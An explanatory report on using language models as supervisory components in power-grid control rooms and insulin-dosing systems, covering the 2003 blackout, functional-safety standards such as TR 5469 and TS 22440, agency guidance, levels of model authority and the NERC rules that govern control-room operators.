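# Language models as supervisors of power grids, medical devices and other life-critical systems: how approval works and what the standards lack

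## Supervisory control, safety functions and language models

Power grids, chemical plants, railway signals and insulin pumps run under automatic control. A computer reads sensors, compares the readings with a target, and moves a valve, breaker or motor to correct any difference. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office information technology. Some of it is life-critical, meaning that a failure or wrong action can kill or seriously injure people. Engineers and regulators have been writing standards for such systems for several decades, and most of those standards are written for software whose behaviour can be specified in advance and then checked.

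Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not software of that kind, but researchers have begun to test them in supervisory control, the layer that sets targets, changes operating modes, handles alarms and overrides the automatic controllers below it. A language-model component is a part of the control system whose output comes from a large language model, together with any tools the model can call. The two examples used here are an assistant in the control room of a high-voltage transmission grid, which reads the state of the network and proposes actions to the operators, and an agent that manages the insulin doses of a person with diabetes.

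### From the sensor to the control room

The smallest unit of a control system is the loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the process should have, and calculates a correction, which an actuator carries out. Loops can nest, so that the result of one becomes the set point of another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

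For equipment spread over a large area, operators choose the outermost set points through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. Its central server polls remote stations every few seconds or every minute and sends them new set points when needed.

Engineers commonly sort these layers into levels from 0 to 5 using the Purdue model. The first two columns below follow the version that nine security agencies from seven countries used in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

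| Purdue level | What sits there | In a transmission grid | In an insulin-dosing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Voltage and current sensors, circuit breakers | Glucose sensor under the skin, pump motor |
| 1 | Local controllers | Protective relays, generator controls, remote terminal units | Algorithm that recalculates delivery every few minutes |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA displays and commands | Handset or phone app with alarms and mode changes |
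| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Control-room programs that analyse the whole network | Dose settings that patient and clinician review |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning, markets, corporate systems | Hospital records, the maker's servers |

The insulin column is an analogy, because the Purdue model was developed for industrial plants and an insulin pump combines most of the model's levels in one device and a phone. Grid control rooms do not fit the model perfectly either, since a single suite of programs often spans levels 2 and 3.

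According to CISA and its partners, operators typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3, while language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5 and may work on data exported from the plant. Both example components instead place a language model at levels 2 and 3, where its output can change what the equipment does.

The language model acts on the process indirectly, by supplying settings to a fast controller. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, write this arrangement as a control law, *u* = κ(*x*; θ), where *x* is the state of the process, *u* is the command to the actuator, κ is the controller and θ stands for the settings. The controller runs continuously, while the model updates θ only now and then, leaving it fixed in between. If the settings are off by δ, the command is off by at most *L* times δ, where *L* measures how sharply the controller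 reacts to its settings. Because the error in the command is limited in this way, the usual mathematics of disturbances applies.

That reassurance depends on δ being small, or at least rarely large, which Du and Chan assume. They call the result a design template, not a theorem. The fixed settings are also a risk, because an agent that runs once a day can leave a wrong insulin setting in force for 24 hours.

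### Control and protection

Control keeps a process where its operators want it. When control fails or is not enough, protection takes over and brings the equipment to a safe state, in which it can remain without harm. A safety function is the action that does this for a specific hazard. In an example from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes many of the standards in this field, a valve must open within 2 seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that limit how often it may fail.

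Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly when needed. One example is a sensor that cuts power to an overheating motor. *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, a basic guide, explains that insulation that withstands the heat does not count as functional safety, even though it may guard against the same hazard.

Designers have traditionally kept protection physically and logically separate from control, so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer products combine them and let them exchange data, but NIST notes that the safety part must still meet the same standard. In a power grid, a protective relay detects a fault and opens a breaker under its own local program, without waiting for the control centre. An insulin pump may stop delivery when glucose falls too low, and it caps the size of a dose.

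Language-model designs can rely on the same division. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design in which agents propose corrective actions for a faulty plant, and another agent checks the simulated result against the plant's interlocks and operating limits, mostly with fixed rules. If the agents don't find a safe plan in time, the safety system takes control.

A supervisor's reliability matters even when the protection beneath it is sound, because that protection does not cover every serious hazard. A relay that opens a faulted line protects that line but shifts its power onto the neighbouring ones. An insulin pump cannot take back insulin it has already delivered, and a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none for many hours is also in danger. Managing hazards like these depends heavily on the supervisory layer.

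### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost load at 61,800 megawatts and the cost to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Some areas had no power for four days.

The trouble started in northern Ohio, in the area that the utility FirstEnergy controlled. The alarm software in its control room was ordinary supervisory software with no safety rating. Shortly after 14:14 it stalled while processing an alarm, and no further alarms reached the screens or printers. A control system can alert operators when its alarms fail, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

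At 14:41 the main server failed, and the alarm program, still stalled, moved to a backup server. The backup failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff received automatic pages about the servers and restarted the main one by 15:08. They believed they had solved the problem, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked. An operator first told them at 15:42 that the alarms were not working.

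By then three 345-kilovolt lines had touched overgrown trees and tripped, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss shifted power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring utilities and the regional coordinator telephoned, but the operators discounted the calls because their screens showed no new alarms. The rest of the control system was still collecting valid measurements and could still send commands, so the operators could have read the data by hand if they had known they needed to. Soon after 16:10 the northeastern grid broke into separate islands.

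Protection could not make up for this. The relays correctly disconnected the faulted lines, but northern Ohio had few automatic schemes for cutting off some customers to save the rest. According to the Task Force's analysis, once the second line was lost, only heavy cuts around Cleveland could have relieved the third. The operators had to decide whether to make those cuts, but they did not know they faced that decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* quotes Spencer Abraham, the US energy secretary, calling the blackout "largely preventable" when the investigators first reported. He added that nothing could have contained it once it passed a certain size.

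The alarm failure was only one cause of the event. The Task Force named four groups of causes: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system's weaknesses, its operators' lack of awareness that afternoon, the trees, and weak support from the regional reliability organisations. The alarm failure belongs to the second group, and it took away the operators' best chance of noticing the problem while they could still act. Investigators had looked for a cyberattack and instead found a "silent failure of the alarm function" (The Register, 2004), and the software story stuck. BTW Media rightly objects that this story reduces a long chain of failures to one defective application.

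The outage caused deaths, but the number is uncertain. New York City's official count was 6, according to Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012). In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell modelled deaths from all causes in the city and estimated about 90 more than usual.

Official counts of blackout deaths typically differ from statistical estimates. An outage of about ten hours hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, with eight reported deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over that day and the next two, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300, and found no clear excess in Portugal. Over the full week, the Spanish excess was no longer distinguishable from zero, possibly because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died soon anyway. The exact toll of any one blackout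 is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that large outages kill people is reasonably good.

### Laws, standards and guidance

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) identified seven violations of its standards in the 2003 blackout. It could not enforce those standards, because utilities followed them voluntarily. Congress and the federal energy regulator later made grid reliability standards mandatory, and NERC, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, enforces them.

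The episode shows why a rule's legal standing matters as much as its content. A law binds everyone it covers. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include the safety components used to run an electricity supply (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026, *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*). A mandatory standard is a technical document that a law has made binding, as happened to NERC's standards.

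A voluntary standard binds only those who adopt it or sign a contract that names it. But according to IEC, safety regulators use international standards as their measure of "accepted good practice", so a firm that ignored one would have to explain why after an accident. The document from CISA and its partners, including its warning against using language models in safety decisions, is guidance, which is advice with no penalty for ignoring it.

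Five families of standards come up repeatedly:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems.
- IEC 61511 is its version for the process industries, such as refineries and chemical plants.
- IEC 62304 sets out how makers must develop and maintain the software in medical devices.
- ISO 14971 covers how makers of medical devices identify, judge and reduce risks.
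- NERC's reliability standards govern the planning, operation and cybersecurity of the North American high-voltage grid.

A component that only gives advice may still fall under functional safety standards. The IEC lists decision-support tools as a possible application of IEC 61508 where wrong results affect safety.

### What makes language models a poor fit

A British study reproduced by IEC helps explain why standards of this sort concentrate on specification and change. It examined 34 incidents in which control systems failed in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them and in changes made after commissioning in another 20%. The sample is small, so the percentages should not be given much weight. Still, these were the two most common causes, and specification and change are also where language models are hardest to manage.

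The pressure-valve rule above is a complete specification. An engineer can test it by raising the pressure to 2.6 bar and timing the valve. Nobody can write the equivalent for a language model, because its possible inputs are too open-ended to list with the right output for each. They might include a question in an operator's own words, a maintenance note or a patient's message about lunch. A tester can only check a sample of them.

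A model can also give different outputs for the same input because developers usually build in randomness, as CISA and its partners explain. Du and Chan therefore treat the settings a model returns as a draw from a probability distribution. An engineer can reduce this variation, and can perhaps remove it on a computer the utility controls. Removing it makes a test repeatable, but the answer may still be wrong, and a slightly reworded alarm may still lead to a different recommendation.

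Errors in a language model's output can also be harder to notice than a sensor failure. Language models sometimes produce false statements that are fluent and plausible, which researchers call hallucinations. A broken sensor often shows zero or a reading that never changes, though operators can miss even these signs. In 2003, the pens on FirstEnergy's paper charts drew flat lines while the servers were down, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

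Finally, an outside supplier usually owns the model and may host, retrain or retire it, so the behaviour that the utility or device maker tested can change without any action on their part. Running a downloadable model on local machines avoids this problem but not the others.

Control rooms already use learned models that are far easier to assess than language models. A load-forecasting model takes in temperatures, dates and past demand and predicts demand in megawatts, which operators can compare with actual demand the next day. An anomaly detector on a generator takes a fixed set of vibration and temperature signals and returns a score. Such models can also be opaque, and they lose accuracy as conditions move away from their training data. But an engineer can state their inputs and outputs exactly, measure their error and set a limit on it. Experience with them is of rather little use in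 assessing a component that reads free text and proposes what to do next.

### The two examples in figures

The control-room assistant proposes 20 actions a day, or about 7,300 a year, such as switching a line in or out, changing a generator's output or reclassifying an alarm. Mylonas and colleagues tested a closely similar real system on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, a computer model fed with measurements from the grid. Its language model selects analysis tools from an approved list, and an operator must approve any action with side effects before it is carried out. This matches existing practice, in which certified operators make the switching decisions.

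The insulin agent adjusts one patient's dose once a day. It reads the glucose record, the meals and anything the patient has written, and changes the settings that the pump's own algorithm uses, but it does not command individual deliveries. If one output in a thousand were wrong, the assistant would make about seven wrong proposals a year, and the agent would make about one wrong adjustment every 2.7 years.

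## Deciding how much authority the model will have

A utility or device maker first has to decide what the model may do without human involvement, because that determines which rules apply and what to test. The model can have one of six levels of authority, each leaving people less to do than the one below it.

| Rung | Control-room assistant | Insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Reports that a line is close to its limit | Shows that glucose ran high every night this week |
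| Recommend | Suggests lowering a generator's output, and the operator enters the command | Suggests more overnight insulin, and the patient or clinician enters the setting |
| Act after approval | Prepares the command and sends it once the operator approves | Prepares the setting and loads it once the patient approves |
| Act unless vetoed | Sends the command after five minutes unless the operator stops it | Changes the setting at 22:00 unless the patient stops it |
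| Act alone | Sends the command and logs it | Changes the setting each day and logs it |
| Override other controllers | Blocks a relay from opening a breaker | Turns off the pump's low-glucose stop or exceeds its dose cap |

The assistant is at the second or third level of authority, since an operator decides on every proposal it makes. The insulin agent acts alone, within the limits set by the pump.

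An operator given only the information that a line is heavily loaded has to think of possible responses. If the software also recommends one, the operator may never consider the others. At the third rung, the operator no longer retypes the command, which prevents typing errors but removes a chance to notice the wrong breaker number. The software now needs access to the control network too. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access back in, and only the first two rungs fit such designs easily.

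On the fourth rung, a change goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, even if the patient is asleep or the operator is on the phone. Under approval, the change would wait for an answer. Which is safer depends on the hazard. A mistaken increase in insulin does less harm if it has to wait, but waiting was dangerous in the 2003 blackout because only prompt cuts in load could have helped.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one in a thousand of the assistant's 7,300 yearly proposals is wrong, and that operators catch nine in ten of the wrong ones they examine. If they examine every proposal, fewer than one wrong action a year reaches the grid. If they examine only half, as could easily happen under a veto, about four do. If the assistant acts alone, about seven do. Research on over-reliance suggests that the assumed catch rate is optimistic.

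Overriding is different in kind, because it removes the layer that would have caught the model's mistakes. Even an override that only moves equipment towards a safe state can do harm, for example by tripping a breaker unnecessarily or stopping insulin delivery for a long time.

Designers also have to choose a component's level of authority separately for each type of action. The assistant needs approval to switch a line, but its designers might let it reclassify alarms on its own.

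### Usage levels and technology classes

The main international document on AI in safety systems is TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is a technical report, so it describes methods but imposes no requirements. When it appeared, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade it. IEC 61508 advises against AI at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022).

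TR 5469 classifies each use of AI on two axes. One is the usage level, which depends mostly on how close the AI is to a safety function. The definitions below follow the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The examples do not come from that edition.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Grid example | Insulin example |
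|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, and can make automated decisions | Model disconnects customers to stop a collapse | Model decides when low glucose stops the pump |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but makes no automated decisions | Model diagnoses faults in a protective relay | Model diagnoses faults in the low-glucose stop |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Model helps write the code that disconnects customers | Model helps write the code of the low-glucose stop |
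| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | Model helps write a relay-fault display | Model helps write a sensor-fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Model shifts power between lines, so relays act more or less often | Model changes doses, so the low-glucose stop acts more or less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with segregation and controls that prevent any effect on it | Model summarises last month's log for managers | Model drafts an annual summary for the patient's file |

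The other axis is the technology class. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand would often qualify. In class II, those standards cover only part of the development and review, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods to cover the rest. In class III, engineers cannot identify enough requirements and methods to do so. A single product may contain all three classes. For example, the program libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely class II or III.

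The two axes together determine what a developer has to do:

- Class I technology can follow existing functional safety standards at every usage level.
- Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs those standards' approach to risk reduction plus a tailored set of extra requirements. The developer assembles these from the report's material on risk factors, testing, system architecture and development processes.
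- Class III technology at levels A1 to C has no accepted route, because the drafters knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough.
- At level D, existing standards are enough whatever the class.

At levels A1 to C the AI may learn only during development, while at level D it may go on learning in service. It is unclear whether the restriction at levels A1 to C would rule out a model that keeps notes on a patient from one day to the next, since the notes change its behaviour without changing its parameters.

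Usage levels mostly describe what a decision can affect, whereas rungs describe who makes it. A model that only informs may still affect a safety function, and one that acts alone might affect none. TR 5469 has its own scale of automation, from no automation through assistance and several grades of automation to full autonomy, but that scale does not distinguish approval from veto. The difference would matter a great deal to a sleeping patient, who cannot veto an action.

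### Where a language-model supervisor falls

Both example components fit best at level C. Neither performs a safety function, but supervisors constantly affect how often a safety system has to act, which is called its demand rate. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers this rate.

Suppose a safety function fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If it has to act once a year, it fails about once in 1,000 years. If a supervisor runs the equipment closer to its limits and the function has to act ten times a year, it fails about once in 100 years, even though the function itself has not changed.

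Small design changes can move a component to A1. An insulin agent that may adjust the glucose level at which the pump stops delivery is inside the safety function, and so is an assistant that can disconnect customers by itself in an emergency. Alarm handling is harder to classify. TR 5469's definition of a safety function includes non-electronic measures, such as a trained person's response. If a utility's safety analysis relies on an operator responding to an alarm, an assistant that can hide or downgrade that alarm is arguably part of the measure. It seems prudent to treat the assistant as A2, or as A1 if it downgrades alarms by itself, though TR 5469 does not settle the question.

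Some designers will prefer level D, which allows any class of technology. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to improve operators' awareness. Its designers put the AI at level D because a separate emergency shutdown system, running on a conventional safety controller, performs the safety function. That is reasonable if the shutdown system can handle the leak on its own. The same argument would be poor for the control-room assistant, because relays that worked correctly did not prevent the 2003 blackout.

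The technology class is easier to judge. In TR 5469, the obstacles to verifying learned systems include the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour. All of these apply to a language model that reads free text, so it is class III on any straightforward reading. Designers can fairly argue for class II if they confine the model tightly. For example, the assistant might be able to return only one of 40 permitted actions, with ordinary software checking each action against the state of the network. Engineers could then write requirements for every action and test the checking software by conventional means. The model could still choose the wrong action, so the argument works only if every permitted action is tolerable when it is wrong.

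An unconfined language-model supervisor is therefore level C, class III, for which TR 5469 offers no way to proceed. Its developer can narrow the component until it can be justified as class II, or reduce its influence until level D describes it accurately. The developer can also leave the model as it is and use conventional safety functions to protect the equipment it controls, which is within the scope of TR 5469.

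Human approval does not clearly solve the problem. TR 5469 uses "supervisor" to mean whatever validates or approves the AI's decisions, which is nearly the reverse of a model that supervises controllers. This supervisor can be a technical control function or a person, who can use "what if" simulations to help decide. But TR 5469 warns that a human in the loop sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice, and the driver, who does not know about the ice, takes over because the slow driving makes no sense to them.

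### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, which can set requirements, unlike TR 5469. They first planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 they closed that project and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples of application.

All three parts of TS 22440 cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. According to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, users should apply the document together with existing functional safety standards. So TS 22440 will supplement IEC 61508, not replace it.

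BSI, the British standards body, describes a joint working group of specialists in AI and in functional safety. Its summary of part 3 includes specific detail on machine learning and general material on how security threats can affect safety. The scope covers all types of AI technology unless the text states otherwise, so it includes language models, although the summary does not single them out.

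The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026 the hydrogen system's designers still listed the specification as under development. A utility starting a project now can follow its progress but cannot claim compliance with it.

### The agencies' guidance of December 2025

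CISA and its partners approached the subject from cybersecurity, and their guidance is more direct about language models. It includes a table of example uses at each Purdue level:

- At level 0, field devices supply data for training models.
- At level 1, small pre-trained models on local controllers spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state.
- At level 2, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators.
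- At level 3, models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators.
- At levels 4 and 5, AI systems, including agents and language models, improve business processes and analyse exported data.

Language models appear only in the last of these table entries. The table gives examples rather than limits, and recommending actions to operators at level 3 is close to what the control-room assistant does.

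The agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, which could mislead an operator. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing concerns about safety and delay.

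"Safety decisions" could mean only the decisions made by a safety function, or any decision that might lead to injury. The narrow reading lets the control-room assistant propose switching, while the broad one would rule out much of its work. The narrow reading fits better because the guidance also allows AI recommendations and active control within limits. On that reading, the first three rungs are compatible with the guidance, acting unless vetoed and acting alone need strong justification, and overriding protection conflicts with the guidance. The guidance is addressed to owners of critical infrastructure, so it does not formally apply to an insulin pump, although the same reasoning does.

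The agencies also distinguish passive AI from active AI. They suggest putting a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing change-approval process. They urge caution with active systems, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI is changing the control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger a human decision. They also want a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation at thresholds set in advance.

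### How well the reasons hold up in 2026

Language models have improved a great deal in the year since the agencies wrote. The strongest can now carry out long technical tasks with little help, using simulation tools as they work. An assistant that runs a power-flow calculation before it proposes a switching operation is less likely to make up a figure for the load on a line than one that answers from memory. The phrase "not reliable enough" therefore describes models' abilities less accurately than it did a year ago.

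It still holds as a description of what anyone has shown. An assessor needs to know how often the model is wrong in this control room, including under rare conditions, and a high score on difficult problems elsewhere does not provide that error rate. Hallucinations also become harder to catch as they become rarer, since operators get less practice at spotting them.

Delay matters less for supervision than for protection. A relay has to act in a fraction of a second, and a language model should not do that job. But before the August 2003 blackout, the second line tripped 27 minutes after the first, and the third tripped nine minutes after that. A model that takes a minute to respond is fast enough for events at that pace.

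Other risks that the agencies list depend little on how capable the model is. It is difficult to establish why a model made a particular choice, and the agencies consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for operational technology. A model can write out reasons for its advice, but those reasons may not be what produced it. People will probably depend on the model more, and lose more of their manual skill, as it improves. Some parts of the warning therefore hold up better than others, and the strongest part now is the lack of evidence.

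### The case for using the models

Operators have too much to read and sometimes too little time to read it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) reports that grid operators rely on firsthand experience and limited data. Marcelo Elizondo, a technical lead there, says that when they review data for market operations, they can have "as little as three hours to make important decisions." That deadline is tight but leaves time for a person to check a recommendation, while a cascade of line failures may not.

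The US Department of Energy is paying for research on this problem through its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets goals of making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving cost and reliability by at least 10%. The department also treats utilities' low tolerance for risk as a reason for government to develop and validate the tools.

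PNNL is one of nine national laboratories working on a proposed AI platform to support grid operators in real time. The laboratories plan to train it on grid control data, past disturbances and stress tests, and operators will then test it. KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026) describes another Genesis project, led by researchers at Arizona State University, to build an AI that assesses stresses on the grid and offers operators solutions. Both projects appear to be intended to inform operators and recommend actions.

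Little of this grid work is evidence for language models in particular. The department's plan for the grid names deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Brookhaven Lab is leading a $14.2 million, three-year Genesis project on a model that simulates the grid. The project aims to run a billion scenarios in 24 hours, mainly to help planners connect new loads. A language model might call such a tool and explain its results, but the simulation would do most of the analysis.

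Outside the grid, a language model has a more central part in a Genesis project on geothermal reservoirs. According to PNNL, it will coordinate specialised physics programs and give operators steering advice through a chat interface. PNNL's list of funded projects also includes work on the autonomous operation of small nuclear reactors, so the programme's goals already go beyond advice.

The 2003 blackout is a good argument for giving a model the lowest level of authority. An assistant that read the control system's measurements directly, and alerted the operators that a line was out and no alarm had sounded, could have given them perhaps half an hour or more to respond. It would not have needed any authority over the grid. But its data feed would have had to be independent of the alarm program, or it too would have given no warning.

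### When advice becomes control

A component can gain authority without any change to its design documents, usually because operators have too much work to check its proposals properly. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the assistant's 20 daily proposals take up more than three hours of an operator's day. If the log shows that operators approve each proposal in 15 seconds, they spend five minutes a day on all 20, and the model is in effect making the decisions.

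The insulin agent could drift in the same way. Suppose its maker moves it down to the third rung, so that the patient must approve each new setting on a phone. After a few months of good results, many patients would probably tap "accept" without reading, and the model would in practice be setting the dose.

An assessor can look for several signs:

- People approve proposals faster than they could read them, or approve them in batches.
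- The operator's only view of the situation comes from the model, for instance because it ranks or hides the alarms.
- Refusing takes more effort than accepting, such as a written justification that approval does not need.
- Another program reads the recommendation and acts on it before anyone has approved it.
- The deadline for a decision is shorter than the time a check would take.
- Staff can no longer run the shift, or the patient can no longer choose a dose, when the model is off.

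A high approval rate does not by itself show that an operator is failing to check the model's proposals. If only one proposal in a thousand is wrong, a perfectly careful operator would approve 99.9% of them. An assessor can learn much more by planting some wrong proposals, in a simulator or under close control, or by turning the assistant off for a shift and seeing whether the work continues.

### What a standard would have to define

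TR 5469 gives assessors a vocabulary, and the agencies' guidance gives owners sensible advice, but neither defines what counts as a real human decision. The agencies observe that international technical standards for AI are written mostly for office information technology. ISO and IEC have published a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, TS 8200:2024, which *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists among its general AI standards. The specification is a useful starting point, but it does not set rules for approving switching in a control room or an insulin setting at home.

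A standard for language-model supervisors would have to assign authority for each type of action and state what happens when nobody responds to a request for approval. It would also need to set a minimum review time, give reviewers a source of information that does not pass through the model, and set a minimum rate at which they must catch planted errors for their approval to count as a safeguard. The reviewers and the model need separate measures. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes some that could help for the model, including the rate of unsafe actions, whether an agent's actions wait for confirmation, and whether a person can interrupt it.

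The indirect effects at level C also need a limit. A standard could cap how far a supervisor may raise the demand rate on the protection beneath it, and require the owner to measure that rate before and after installation. The standard would also have to specify which methods, if any, bring a language model from class III to class II. Otherwise each developer will argue separately with each assessor about which methods are enough.

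Finally, the standard would need rules for moving between rungs. Moving up should require new evidence and a fresh approval, even if the software has not changed. Moving down should be quick, and it should be automatic after some triggers, such as a lost data feed or several planted errors missed in a row. For the insulin agent, moving down could mean returning to the last settings a clinician approved, if they are still safe for the patient.

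## Finding the rules that apply in a power grid control room

Once a utility has decided what the assistant may do, it has to find the rules that apply. In North America, the rules cover what a grid company must achieve and who may work as a control room operator, but they barely cover the software. The EU's AI Act does regulate the software, but its main duties for electricity supply do not apply until December 2027.

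### Who makes the North American rules

NERC writes the reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Six regional bodies help monitor compliance and enforce the standards. There are over 100 standards and more than 1,800 registered companies, according to *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024. In Canada, the provinces decide whether to adopt the standards. Québec's energy regulator adopted one of the standards below in June 2017, and British Columbia made another mandatory in October 2020.

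The standards assign duties to types of organisation. A transmission operator is the company that runs the high-voltage lines in its area, a balancing authority keeps generation and demand matched, and a reliability coordinator watches a wider region and can direct both. A transmission operator uses the control-room assistant, and the person at the desk is called a "system operator".

### Giving and obeying instructions

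The standard closest to the assistant's work is NERC's TOP-001, *Transmission Operations*. It requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". For example, the operator can open one of its own breakers or instruct a power station to cut its output. The station must comply unless it physically cannot or complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it cannot comply, it must report that.

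NERC's IRO-001, *Reliability Coordination* (2017), gives reliability coordinators the same power over transmission operators, power stations and others. An earlier version used the narrower term "reliability directive". The drafters replaced that term after FERC argued that directives should be mandatory at all times, not only in emergencies.

A wrong proposal can therefore affect companies other than the one that made it. If the assistant names the wrong generator and the operator approves, the power station has to obey unless one of the exceptions applies, and suspecting a mistake is not one of them. Its staff would probably call to check first, but the standard gives them no clear right to wait for an answer.

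NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, and a system operator as an individual at a control centre. A message the assistant sent by itself would not seem to qualify as an operating instruction, so nobody would be bound to obey it.

The words "its own actions" contain no such limit. Grid companies already act through automatic equipment, including schemes that disconnect generators when a particular line fails. TOP-001 does not stop a utility from letting the assistant switch the utility's own lines unattended, even though it could not give a binding order to a neighboring power station. This is odd because the risk to the grid may be the same in both cases.

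TOP-001 also sets deadlines. At least every 30 minutes, the transmission operator must ensure that someone or something assesses the present state of the network and how further failures would affect it. If the assessment shows that a limit has been exceeded, the company must start its plan to correct the problem. It must also notify its reliability coordinator when monitoring or assessment tools fail for 30 minutes or more. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled, and 88 minutes passed before an operator told the computer staff. Under the present rule, at least two assessments would have been due in that time.

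The deadlines still apply if the assistant breaks down, so a utility that uses it for part of the assessment needs another way to finish within half an hour.

### Checking data, analysis and alarms

TOP-010, NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, comes closest to regulating what software produces. It requires a transmission operator to set its own criteria for the quality of its data and of the analysis in its 30-minute assessments. The company must show that quality to its control room staff and act when it is poor. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of criteria, such as whether a calculation converged and how far its results differ from the measurements.

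Those criteria suit a program that calculates power flows but are less useful for a recommendation in words. Ordinary software could usefully check every figure in the assistant's answer against the calculation it came from, but the proposed action could still be wrong even if all the figures were right.

Conventional machine learning is easier to fit into TOP-010. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the regional body Texas RE, Dziho (2026) describes a small demonstration model that flags points on a network at risk of voltage trouble. In the test, it flagged 16 of the 21 points at risk and wrongly flagged 2 of the 24 normal ones. A utility could write limits on the rates of missed points and false alarms into its procedure. To do the same for the assistant, the utility would first need a large set of grid situations with agreed right answers, but many situations have several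 acceptable actions.

TOP-010 also addresses the kind of failure that FirstEnergy suffered by requiring each transmission operator to have a monitor that notifies its operators when the alarm program fails. The drafters removed the word "independent" from the requirement, so the monitor may run inside the same system, but NERC explains that it must not fail together with the alarm program. A common design is a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence triggers a warning.

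A heartbeat check would not catch a language model that runs normally but ranks a critical alarm last. The standard does not specify whether an assistant that sorts or hides alarms is part of the alarm program. If it is, the utility needs a monitor that can detect incorrect sorting, which is much harder than detecting a stall.

The rules on keeping evidence were not designed for rare errors either. The British Columbia version of TOP-010 requires a company to keep evidence on the quality of its analysis for a rolling 30 days. The assistant makes about 600 proposals in that time. If one in a thousand is wrong, there is a 55% chance that none of those 600 is wrong.

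### Certifying the people at the desk

NERC's standard PER-003, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires a transmission operator to fill each real-time operating position with someone who holds a valid NERC certificate. The certificate covers competence in transmission operations, emergencies, system operations, protection and control, and voltage. Any failure to staff a position this way is a violation of the highest severity.

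A footnote lets people without a certificate, such as trainees, perform reliability tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the tasks. The footnote refers to personnel, so it does not literally cover software. It is still the best existing precedent for the assistant, because a model that recommends, or that acts after approval, has roughly the role of a trainee.

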